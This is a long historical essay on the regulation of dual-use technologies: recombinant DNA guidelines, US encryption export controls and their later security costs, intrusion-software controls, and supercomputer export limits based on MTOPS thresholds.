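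The scientists' caution also hurt them. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that people took the voluntary pause as an admission of guilt. Scientists who saw what followed in Cambridge had some reason to keep quiet about the next risk they noticed.

### Why Congress never closed the gap

In July 1976 Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Ford to find a way to apply the guidelines to all research, public and private. A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that this would require a new law. Members of Congress were already writing their own bills. Talbot counts 16 in 1977 alone, and Fredrickson counts 12 in that Congress. The bills ranged from licensing laboratories to banning the research completely until someone had assessed the risk.

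Most scientists paid little attention to Congress until 23 February 1977, when NIH invited their leaders to hear passages from the proposed legislation, including the heavy penalties. Over the following months, scientists and their organisations appealed strongly to Congress. Some of those who had asked for the pause in 1974 now argued that their fears had been exaggerated, and that a law would create a costly bureaucracy while adding little safety. They could point to more than 250 studies with no sign of harm.

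Supporters of legislation were also divided, especially over whether a federal law should stop towns like Cambridge from setting stricter rules. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. In 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson proposed a much weaker bill, which would only have required people not bound by the guidelines to notify the government of their work. Congress didn't act on that bill either, so the government never had even a complete list of the private laboratories.

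### Why NIH relaxed the rules

NIH loosened the guidelines in several steps. In December 1978 it lowered many containment levels, exempted the experiments that seemed safest and set up a regular procedure for further changes. In January 1980 it lowered the levels for work with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of all studies. Another reduction followed in November. In July 1981 NIH exempted work with K-12 from the guidelines.

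By then two scientists, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, had proposed going much further and turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no punishment for breaking it. The advisory committee published a version of their proposal for comment in December 1981. Susan Gottesman, who chaired a working group on the question, proposed an alternative that kept the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH money and required advance review of some experiments. The committee chose her version by 17 votes to 3 in February 1982, and NIH adopted it in April.

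One explanation is that the evidence changed. In June 1977 specialists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding foreign DNA couldn't make it cause disease. Fredrickson later regretted that the scientists who wrote the guidelines hadn't consulted such experts earlier. On his account, the original rules were partly a mistake by molecular biologists working outside their field.

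NIH itself ran the most direct test. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested whether a harmless bacterium could carry a virus's genes into an animal and start an infection. They chose polyoma, a virus that easily infects mice, put its DNA into K-12 bacteria, and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. The mice given the live bacteria did not become infected.

This result would mean little if polyoma DNA could never infect a mouse without the rest of the virus. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (1979), Israel, Chan and colleagues, the same group, tested the DNA alone. Injecting as little as a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of a microgram could infect a mouse, although the DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the whole virus. Mice that ate far larger amounts did not become infected. The DNA was therefore dangerous if it got into the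 body's tissues, but the bacteria apparently failed to deliver it there. These experiments covered only one virus and one kind of bacterium, so they couldn't show that every combination was safe.

The other explanation is that researchers and companies wanted the rules gone, and the dates give it some support. The polyoma DNA study came out in March 1979, three months after NIH's first big relaxation, and NIH didn't propose a formal risk assessment programme until that April. A lawsuit to block the Rowe and Martin experiments was before a court until March 1978. The first relaxation was therefore based more on expert opinion and the absence of accidents than on any published test of this kind. The absence of accidents was weak evidence by itself, since the laboratories had been working under strict containment. Most of the people judging the evidence belonged to the profession that would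 benefit from looser rules.

Lobbying doesn't fully explain why the guidelines were loosened, though. In 1982 a Nobel laureate asked for them to become voluntary, and they probably would have if researchers had simply got what they wanted. But the advisory committee, which NIH had enlarged and given members from outside biology, refused by a wide margin. Companies also had little to gain from looser guidelines, since the guidelines didn't bind them. The safety record since 1981 is better evidence than the earlier record, because laboratories have done a huge amount of K-12 work under lighter rules without causing any known public health crisis.

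Evidence about safety seems to explain most of the relaxation in containment requirements, even if some of it arrived after the decisions. Lobbying better explains why Congress never extended the rules to private firms. Finding that the K-12 strain of E. coli was safe justified relaxing the rules for K-12, but not exempting a company that worked with something more dangerous.

### Work without federal money in 2025

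The funding condition remained after the original fears had faded. Tennessee Tech's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2014) said that compliance was mandatory for every institution with NIH money for recombinant DNA research. By then the guidelines also covered synthetic DNA, which a machine builds from chemicals instead of copying it from an organism.

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on biological research safety that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which can make a germ more infectious or more harmful, until officials had written a new policy. Institutions that broke the new terms could lose their federal life-science grants. Trump also asked officials for a strategy to limit and track research done without federal money, and for a proposal to Congress wherever they lacked the legal power to do so. Kennedy and Javits had raised the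 problem of research outside federal funding with President Ford in 1976.

Screening DNA orders could narrow the gap, because many laboratories, whoever funds them, buy synthetic DNA from specialist suppliers. A supplier that screens checks the requested sequence and the customer before shipping. But when Trump signed the executive order, no federal law required every supplier to do this. A 2024 federal framework instead directed buyers with federal research money to use suppliers that screened. Trump ordered a revision of the framework and asked for a plan to cover other buyers. Tests have found that some suppliers fill orders that screening should stop.

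## Encryption: the attempt to restrict published mathematics and software, 1976 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Gene splicing needs a laboratory, but anyone with an ordinary computer can use strong encryption once the method is public. Before the 1970s, as Vermeer notes, the US Defense Department made and used encryption products and hardly anyone else wanted them. Then banks and other businesses began sending valuable data between computers, and university researchers began publishing ways to protect it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications, feared losing sources as encryption spread. It tried to slow the research, and the government later concentrated on restricting exports of encryption products.

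### Keys and key length

A key is a number that controls how a program scrambles a message. In older systems the sender and receiver use the same key, so they have to share it secretly in advance. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap.

For example, Alice and Bob openly choose the numbers 23 and 5. Alice secretly picks 6, raises 5 to the power of 6, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, which is 8. Bob secretly picks 15, does the same and sends 19. Alice then raises Bob's 19 to the power of 6, Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power of 15, and each divides by 23. Both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared key, though neither of them sent it. An eavesdropper could work out the key from numbers this small, but with numbers hundreds of digits long the known methods take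 far too long. In 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, a system in which each person publishes one key for encrypting messages to them and keeps another secret for decrypting.

British government mathematicians had found both methods by 1974 and kept them secret until 1997, but the secrecy did not stop the Americans from finding them a few years after the British did.

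Computers store keys as bits, which are 0s or 1s. Adding one bit doubles the number of possible keys, because every old key can now end in either 0 or 1, and so doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, which is 65,536 times as many. A computer testing a million keys a second would need just under two weeks to try every 40-bit key and almost 2,300 years to try every 56-bit key. Encrypting with the longer key takes the user's computer almost no extra work.

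Key length gave officials a convenient performance threshold, a number above which a rule applies, like the speed limits they set for exported computers. But key lengths can't be compared directly across systems. An RSA key has to be much longer than a symmetric cipher's key to provide the same security, because there are faster ways to attack RSA than trying every key.

### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

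The NSA first asked the National Science Foundation to stop funding research on cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers. The foundation paid for much of the academic work in the field. Vermeer reports that the attempt failed.

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers, received a letter from J. A. Meyer, one of its members. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets*, he complained that the institute was "publishing and exporting" articles on a subject covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Those rules required a licence to export weapons or technical information about them. Meyer warned that a symposium planned for that autumn could expose the institute and its speakers to prosecution.

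The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) recounts that Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. Vermeer describes the warning as coming from the agency, but the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) calls it unofficial, which fits better with Meyer's use of his home address. Stanford's lawyers advised the researchers, and the talks went ahead. Hellman presented two graduate students' work himself, because a long court case would have done more damage to their careers than to his.

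The NSA regarded the Diffie-Hellman method as classified, according to an internal agency history quoted in Stanford Magazine, but no law made it so. Cryptography had no equivalent of the "born classified" rule for nuclear data. Bobby Inman, the NSA's new director, apparently wanted one. He tried to get a bill drafted on the model of the Atomic Energy Act, according to a passage from the magazine that a reader quoted in a comment on Schneier (2014), *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s*. The NSA's history called the bill "dead on arrival."

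The agency did have the Invention Secrecy Act, but the Act applied only when someone sought a patent. The Patent Office compares each application with a list of sensitive subjects and passes possible matches to the relevant agency. If the head of that agency objects to disclosure, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order, according to the Federal Register (2026). The order binds the inventor and anyone else who knows about the invention, and breaking it can lead to fines, prison and the loss of the patent. In peacetime the order lasts a year, but the government can keep renewing it.

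In 1978 the NSA obtained orders against two inventors outside government. One was George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, who had designed an encryption device with money from the National Science Foundation. *Universities, Researches Make Little from Patented Inventions* (Higher Education Daily, 1978) reported that his university protested and the government lifted the order in June. There was no formal appeal, and *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978) credits contacts made by the university's administration.

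The other inventor, Carl Nicolai, wanted to sell a speech scrambler, and NSA officials disagreed about whether to classify it. A declassified document in Schneier (2021), *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, records that the agency's research staff and its staff for protecting American communications were both opposed. One official wrote that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The staff who intercepted foreign communications wanted a secrecy order and got one, but the government lifted it later that year.

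Secrecy orders worked poorly for cryptography, because academics usually publish before they think about patents. American law lets an inventor publish first and still apply for a patent within a year. The inventors of RSA did this, so *Scientific American* had already described the method by the time the Patent Office saw their application. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, argues that the patent reform of 2013 made this problem worse by widening the exceptions for early disclosure. She also thinks the orders may be unconstitutional prior restraints (bans on speech before it happens), but inventors rarely get a court to consider that argument.

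Secrecy orders are still in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 in force at the end of fiscal 2024. The government imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 45 in 2020. A speaker in the recorded talk *Your patent sucks* gives a later total of 6,543 and says that 18 orders were imposed on private inventors in fiscal 2025. Most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors. The NSA sponsored only 2 of the 674 new orders from 2020 to 2024, so it seems to have almost stopped using them against outsiders' cryptography.

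### Review by consent

After the publicity over Davida, and hearings in Congress, Inman began to discuss the problem openly with universities. The American Council on Education set up a study group of academics and NSA representatives. In 1981 the group recommended voluntary prepublication screening by the NSA. The agency would explain any changes it wanted, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would restrain research without proof that publication was harmful.

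Vermeer considers this period a success for the government, because it persuaded academics that the NSA had legitimate interests. The agreement also put little burden on researchers. But it worked only if everyone who had a copy of a paper respected the NSA's wishes. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977. The agency asked the company not to publish Merkle's ciphers, and Xerox, which had large government contracts, agreed. Someone who had received the paper for review gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner for free access to cryptography, who put it on the internet.

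### Forty bits for foreigners

Leung's (2019) thesis *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, which includes cryptography among its historical cases, finds that as a technology matures, the state tries to stop firms as well as researchers from spreading it to adversaries. Encryption firms already needed a licence to export because the State Department kept encryption on the munitions list, alongside weapons. The NSA advised on each licence. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States.

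This was manageable while customers were few and mostly bought hardware, but it became awkward when software companies wanted to put encryption into programs they sold by the million. In 1992 the companies and the government reached a compromise: mass-market software could get quick approval if it used one of two approved ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits.

Netscape, whose web browser made online shopping practical, therefore produced a domestic version with 128-bit keys and an international one with 40-bit keys. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message encrypted by the international version, using about 120 ordinary workstations he already had access to. A government agency with special equipment could presumably do it much faster, which was the purpose of the limit.

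Lotus tried to satisfy both its customers and the NSA. In 1996 it gave the international edition of its Notes software 64-bit keys, but encrypted 24 of those bits so that only the NSA could read them. The agency then had to guess only 40 bits, while any other attacker had to guess all 64.

The rules were especially strange when applied to publishing. In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with encryption programs printed in the back. The department said yes, but when he asked about a disk containing the same programs, it ruled that the disk was a munition. Anyone with the book could have made such a disk by typing in the programs. Officials were trying to keep foreigners from getting working software without censoring books, but this book contained working software.

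### The PGP investigation

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) to give ordinary people strong encryption for their email. He released it free in 1991. An acquaintance put it on computer networks in the United States, and people abroad soon had copies. The government had no shipment to stop at a port and no licence application to refuse.

The Customs Service began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 for exporting munitions without a licence. Prosecutors would have had to show that he was responsible for the export, and that putting software on an American network counted as exporting it. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining their decision. Zimmermann had faced the threat of prison for three years, and the investigation may have frightened other programmers. But it couldn't remove PGP from foreign computers, and the publicity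 made the program famous.

MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable form of the program, as a book in 1995. PGP's company printed the code of a later version as books and exported them legally. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and corrected the errors, and by 1997 they had an international edition that did not break American export law. The work was tedious and took many hours, but once it was done, everyone could copy the result.

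### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, the Clinton administration tried a different approach, encouraging people to use strong encryption that the government could decrypt. The NSA had designed a secret cipher with 80-bit keys, and manufacturers would build it into telephones using a chip called Clipper.

Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of it. When someone made a call, the chip also sent a block of data containing that call's encrypted key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves of the chip's key and combine them to recover the call's key.

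The receiving chip checked the block before decrypting anything, to stop users from leaving it out. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the check used only 16 bits. A user could try random blocks until one passed, after about 65,536 attempts on average. The call would then be strongly encrypted, but the police would have no usable copy of the key.

Blaze's discovery was embarrassing, but Clipper's bigger problem was that few customers wanted it. It was voluntary, so criminals could buy other encryption products, and foreign buyers had no reason to want a phone whose calls the US government could decrypt. Civil liberties groups objected to the government holding the keys, and companies expected poor sales. The government bought most of the Clipper phones itself and had given up on the chip by 1996.

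### The move to Commerce and the 56-bit limit

In 1996 the National Academies judged that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, and that existing policy was inadequate. Vermeer treats this study as the first step toward ending the controls. That November, President Clinton ordered commercial encryption moved from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses.

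The concession was smaller than it looked. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years, but only if they committed to developing "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain users' keys. Key recovery resembled Clipper, except that private organisations could hold the keys. Export controls were usually relaxed when comparable products were available abroad, but Clinton's order excluded encryption from this rule on the grounds that exporting it could still harm national security.

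In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, showed how weak 56-bit keys had become. It built a machine for about $250,000 that took 56 hours to find the key to a message encrypted with the Data Encryption Standard, the government's own 56-bit standard. At some 90 billion keys a second, the machine could have tried every possible key in a little over nine days. Many governments could easily afford such a machine, so limiting keys to 56 bits did not reserve access to encrypted messages for the United States.

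Two months later the administration announced that companies could export 56-bit products without key recovery. It also allowed stronger encryption for favoured industries, starting with banks and later adding insurers, health organisations and online merchants. Browser makers had already developed export browsers that normally used weak keys but switched to 128-bit keys if a bank's website presented a special certificate. The same browser could therefore give a foreigner strong encryption for checking a bank balance but weak encryption for private messages.

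### Why the government gave way in January 2000

The Commerce Department's rule of January 2000 ended the limit on key length for most commercial products. After a single technical review, companies could sell retail encryption of any strength to customers anywhere except in a few embargoed countries. People could put encryption source code online if they sent the government a copy or its web address. Some sales to foreign governments still required licences.

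The availability of encryption abroad was an important cause. In 1999 researchers from George Washington University and NAI Labs counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. The count is weak evidence of the products' quality or sales, and NAI Labs belonged to Network Associates, which sold PGP and wanted looser rules. Even so, a buyer refused by an American company clearly had alternatives. The administration had tried to deal with foreign supply through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. In December 1998 its 33 members agreed to control mass-market encryption above 64 bits, but each country decided how to apply the agreement, and some members were already moving towards wider use of strong encryption.

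Foreign products had existed for years before the government gave way, however, and Clinton's 1996 order had explicitly refused to treat them as a reason to relax the controls. The government gave way as these products created more opposition at home. Software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors and organised a coalition with civil liberties groups. Vermeer finds some evidence of substantial economic harm to the industry. As online commerce grew, the companies could also argue that weak encryption endangered their customers, which gave people outside the software business a reason to support them.

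Their main bill in Congress was the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act, which would have largely freed exports. Its success was uncertain. In 1997 the House Intelligence Committee rewrote an earlier version to require government access to encryption sold inside the United States, the opposite of what its sponsors wanted. By 1999 a majority of the House had co-sponsored a new version. The bill never became law, but the administration risked losing control of the policy if it did nothing, and it announced the change in September 1999, while the bill was waiting for a vote.

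The courts added pressure, though people often exaggerate what they decided. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and sued when the State Department said he needed a licence. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and later that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one. But on 30 September the court decided to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, which sets no precedent. The larger panel never ruled on Bernstein's claim. The case went back to the district court after the January 2000 rule, and that court dismissed it in 2003 because he no longer faced a concrete threat.

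Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his students. He lost in a district court in 1998. In April 2000 the appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code. The ruling is still binding precedent in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. But the court didn't strike down the export controls. It recognised that the government might have good reasons to regulate what code does, and sent the case back for reconsideration under the new January rule. The ruling can't have caused that rule, which was issued three months earlier.

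The threat from Congress seems to best explain the timing. Foreign competition gave companies a reason to lobby, and their lobbying helped produce a majority in the House. Bernstein's May 1999 victory had not been overturned when the administration announced the change, so officials also had reason to fear that a court would take the decision from them. But the Supreme Court never decided whether the government may require a licence to publish code.

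### What remained, and what weak encryption cost

The government relaxed most of the controls without repealing them. Encryption stayed on the Commerce Department's control list, and some products still need a review, a report or a licence. Products designed for the military stayed on the munitions list. In 2021 the department stopped requiring notice of most published encryption code, but kept the requirement for code that uses non-standard cryptography. The department also kept its wider licensing power, and in June 2026 it demanded licences for foreign access to a leading AI developer's most advanced models (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

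The controls failed to keep strong encryption from determined foreign governments and criminals, who could download PGP, buy a foreign product or write a program from published papers. Vermeer concludes that the controls probably limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that the motivated users who most worried the national security community could still get it.

The controls had much more effect on people who never chose their encryption. For most of the 1990s, a person abroad who downloaded an American browser got 40-bit keys by default. Many Americans used the weak version too, because it was easier to obtain or because a company didn't want to maintain two products. This probably made a lot of ordinary communication easier to intercept. The NSA may have found those years valuable, but outsiders can't measure what it learned from them. Criminals and other governments could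 exploit the same weakness.

Support for weak encryption also lasted much longer than the export limits. Web servers and browsers had to include weak "export-grade" methods so that domestic and international versions could connect to each other. After 2000, many developers left these methods in their software, where they seemed harmless because modern programs would normally use something stronger.

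In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw they named FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could change their opening messages so that the website used an old 512-bit RSA key. Some browsers accepted the key even though they hadn't asked for it. The attacker could then break it with rented computers for about $100 and read or alter the traffic. About a third of secure websites, including some run by the US government, still offered the weak keys.

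Two months later another team described Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman. In the small example above, Alice and Bob first agreed on the number 23. Real systems use enormous prime numbers instead, and many servers shared the same ones. The researchers found that an attacker could do most of the computation for a particular 512-bit prime once, in about a week, and then break each connection that used it in about a minute. They found the flaw in more than 8 per cent of the million most popular web domains.

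Vermeer also connects export-grade encryption to weaknesses that researchers found in 2023 in TETRA, a European radio standard used by police and other public safety organisations. One of its ciphers officially had an 80-bit key but reduced it to 32 bits, leaving about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. Buyers had no way to know this because the designers kept the cipher secret.

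### Controls on intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added tools for breaking into computers to their export control list. Journalists and activists had found that European companies were selling spyware to repressive governments, which used it against dissidents. The members wanted to restrict this trade, so their purpose was closer to protecting human rights than to preserving the NSA's access.

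The members defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and to either extract or change data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. They controlled systems for creating, operating or delivering this software, and technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because anyone with an infected computer might then have needed a licence to take the computer abroad.

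Security researchers objected that they needed the same technology to protect people. To prove that a program has a dangerous flaw, a researcher often writes an exploit, a short piece of code that uses the flaw to take control. The researcher may send it to the software's maker in another country or discuss it with colleagues of several nationalities. Companies also hire testers to attack their networks with commercial tools. The definition described how software behaved, and an exploit behaves much the same whether its author wants to repair a computer or spy on its owner.

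When the Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, companies and researchers sent hundreds of comments, most of them critical. They warned that a licence could take weeks or months while attackers were already using a flaw, and that a company might need permission even to share details with its own foreign employees. The department withdrew the draft. That autumn, Hewlett-Packard dropped its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because it was unsure how to comply with the Japanese rules.

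The United States asked the other members for changes, and in December 2017 they exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the wording from "operating" and "communicating with" intrusion software to "command and control", the part an operator uses to direct spyware on other people's devices. The Commerce Department issued a new rule in October 2021, effective March 2022. It allows most exports of these tools without individual licences but restricts sales to certain governments. Exporters also cannot use this exemption if they know, or have reason to know, that the buyer will break into systems without the owners' permission.

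## Supercomputers: export limits overtaken by ordinary machines

A supercomputer looks much easier to control than an encryption program. In the 1980s one could cost tens of millions of dollars, needed special power and cooling, and came from one of a few American and Japanese firms. The US government restricted exports with a limit on computing speed, much as it restricted encryption with a limit on key length. The speed limit worked while supercomputers were a separate kind of machine. But in the 1990s manufacturers began building fast computers from the same processors as office workstations, and the government raised the limit almost a thousandfold in ten years.

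### CoCom and the computer trade

During the Cold War, the Western allies jointly restricted exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they set up in Paris in 1949. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, explains that members kept a common list of restricted goods and that the committee could block a member's export.

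CoCom had no treaty behind it, and enforcement varied. Galeev and Sastry note in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that of the 17 members, only the United States controlled the resale of its goods abroad. Soviet buyers got computers through third countries and by lying about who would use them. They then wasted much of what they got. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all compete for the same IBM machine.

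Until the mid-1980s, American firms needed permission to sell almost any computer to a communist country. Approval depended partly on politics. The Ford administration let Control Data sell several computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, while Carter and Reagan cancelled a number of large sales. Personal computers made requiring permission for each sale impractical, because manufacturers around the world made millions of them and nobody could track where they went. In January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted the requirement for the first of them, including IBM's PC-XT.

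By 1984 Japan was making supercomputers too, and that year it agreed with the United States to coordinate exports. For seven years the two governments worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines. A buyer in a risky country might have to accept 24-hour surveillance, software that recorded what the computer was doing, and limits on who could use the machine.

### MTOPS and the country tiers

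A list of named machines needs revising whenever a new model appears, so the governments moved to a performance threshold. In 1990 CoCom adopted a common measure, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS from its hardware, adjusting for the length of the numbers it handled, so they could rate any computer without running it. A computer's speed on real problems also depended on its software and on how fast data moved between its parts.

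The United States and Japan agreed on a limit of 195 MTOPS in 1991, and the Commerce Department published it in February 1992. The Clinton administration soon proposed raising it to 2,000, but Japan would not accept more than 1,500. CoCom closed in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict. Under its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, one member could sell what another had refused to sell.

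In January 1996 the United States replaced its single limit with four tiers of countries:

- Tier 1, including Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, needed no licence.
- Tier 2, including South America, South-East Asia and South Africa, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3, including Russia, China, India and Pakistan, had two limits: 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and weapons work, and 7,000 for everyone else.
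- Tier 4, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

The table lists the limits from 1992 to 2002 by date of publication or announcement. The last three columns show how fast the tier 3 limit rose.

| Date | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit (MTOPS) | Months since previous limit | Doublings | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1992 | 195 (no tiers yet) | 195 (no tiers yet) | – | – | – |
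| February 1994 | 1,500 (no tiers yet) | 1,500 (no tiers yet) | 24 | 2.9 | 8 |
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 23 | 2.2 | 10 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 42 | 0.8 | 52 |
| February 2000 | 30,000 or 33,000 | 20,000 | 7 | 0.7 | 10 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 7 | 0.5 | 14 |
| January 2001 | none | 85,000 | 4 | 1.6 | 3 |
| January 2002 | none | 190,000 | 12 | 1.2 | 10 |

The tier 3 figures from January 1996 to February 2000 are for civilian buyers. The limit for military buyers rose to 6,500 in 1999, and the government stopped distinguishing between the two in 2000. McLoughlin and Fergusson give both figures for tier 2 in February 2000. In 2001 President Clinton merged tier 2 into tier 1.

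For a buyer in Russia or China, the limit rose by a factor of 974 over 119 months between 1992 and 2002, doubling about once a year on average. But the increases were uneven. The 1996 limit stayed in place for three and a half years, and then the government raised it fifteenfold in thirty months.

Ordinary machines passed most of these limits quickly. The limit of 195 lasted about a year. By February 1993 the workstation maker Silicon Graphics was building machines above it, and one of its employees complained to President Clinton when he visited. By mid-1995, sixteen months after the government set the limit at 1,500, widely sold machines reached 4,000 to 5,000. Analysts expected them to pass 7,000 in late 1996 or 1997, so the 7,000 limit probably stayed in force for about two years after it had lost most of its effect.

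The next three limits lasted four to seven months each, too short to measure how quickly common machines overtook them. The limit of 85,000 MTOPS lasted a year. A single Intel Itanium chip provided 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server with 32 of them provided 190,000, exactly the new limit in 2002. By 2004 the faster desktop computers provided about 12,000 MTOPS each, so sixteen of them together provided slightly more than 190,000.

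### A limit between two lines

An appendix to the National Academies' 1991 review called fixed supercomputer limits obsolete and recommended indexing them. The Commerce and Defense Departments later commissioned a study of how to choose a limit. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995) started from three conditions that would justify having one at all: some important military work must need very fast computers, some country of concern must be able to do that work, and it must be possible to control the computers.

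They turned these conditions into two lines on a scale of computing speed. The lower line is the speed of the fastest computer that a restricted country can get anyway, either by buying a model whose sale nobody can control or by building its own. The upper line is the speed needed for the least demanding important military work that such a computer is too slow to do. A limit is worth keeping only if it falls between the two. A lower limit burdens exporters and denies buyers very little, while a higher one lets buyers have the machines they need for the work it is supposed to prevent.

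Finding the lower line takes some judgement, because computers become harder to control by degrees. Goodman and his co-authors considered a machine's size, price, numbers, sales channels and age, and how easily its owner could make it faster. Manufacturers' estimates of how many machines they could keep track of ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Price mattered because many university and company departments could buy a machine for less than half a million dollars without approval from higher up. The study assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale, when a second-hand market was developing.

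In mid-1995 this put the lower line at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military applications, including developing acoustic sensors and processing radar images, required at least about 7,000. Another, including military weather forecasting and simulating nuclear explosions, required at least about 10,000. A limit of 6,000 would have passed the test.

The study projected that the lower line would reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Once the lower line passed 7,000, the lines would cross for the first group of applications, and no limit could keep the computers needed for them from a restricted country. The government could then set a limit just below 10,000 to protect the second group, until the lower line passed that as well. The policy could continue only while there was important work that ordinary machines could not do.

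Faster computers might make new work possible, but the speed needed for an existing problem tends to fall as programmers find better methods. Much of the best-known military work needed less computing power than one might expect. The designers of the F-22, an advanced American fighter, used a Cray supercomputer with 958 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues concluded that the computing power needed to design a nuclear weapon that would explode could already no longer be controlled.

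Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise with Patrick Homer in 1998. In *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, published by Stanford's arms control centre (CISAC), they judged the controls still viable but much weaker. They had trouble finding applications that were extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue, and that would suffer badly without computers the United States could withhold.

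### Many small machines in place of one large one

The limit applied to each machine, so a buyer could get round it by linking several smaller ones, which is called clustering. This needed only ordinary workstations, an office network and free software from the internet to divide the work. Twenty workstations of 500 MTOPS each have a theoretical total of 10,000 MTOPS. In 1996 a Russian company would have needed a licence to buy a single 10,000-MTOPS machine, but not to buy the twenty workstations.

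A cluster of workstations was not as good as a single supercomputer, whose processors exchanged data 10 to 100 times faster than workstations on a network. Clusters therefore worked best on problems that split into independent parts, such as analysing images or trying encryption keys, the method that broke Netscape's 40-bit encryption. They did much worse at weather forecasting, because the weather in one area affects the next and the processors must constantly exchange results. For this reason Goodman and colleagues did not use clusters to set their lower line, even though they considered clusters impossible to control.

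A buyer could also start with a small machine and enlarge it. Makers of multiprocessor workstations sold basic versions for a few hundred thousand dollars or less, and the owner could add processors later without the manufacturer's help. The owner of a Cray CS6400 could add them while the machine was running. A fully expanded machine might cost over a million dollars and exceed the export limit, but nobody would have had to export it in that form.

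It is hard to say how often restricted countries did either of these things. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that it had asked federal agencies for cases of buyers illegally expanding American machines, and that they provided no evidence of any. A year later a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox concluded that Chinese buyers were clustering smaller computers to get more power. Lewis's *H200*, an essay on export control failures, names this kind of clustering as one of two main weaknesses of the MTOPS limits, along with the steady improvement of chips.

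GAO wanted the government to consider measuring each computer at the largest size its owner could expand it to, or having manufacturers block upgrades. Either rule might have stopped a buyer from expanding a single computer, but the buyer could still have connected twenty machines together.

### Congress adds notices and inspections

The 1996 rules left exporters to decide whether a buyer in a tier 3 country was civilian or military. This was difficult in China, where many state companies had close ties to the army. Two cases alarmed Congress. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained more than a dozen IBM computers without a licence. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to export violations and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million, and the Russians agreed after two years of talks to move the computers to a commercial computing centre. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly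 sold a Sun computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. The Chinese returned it.

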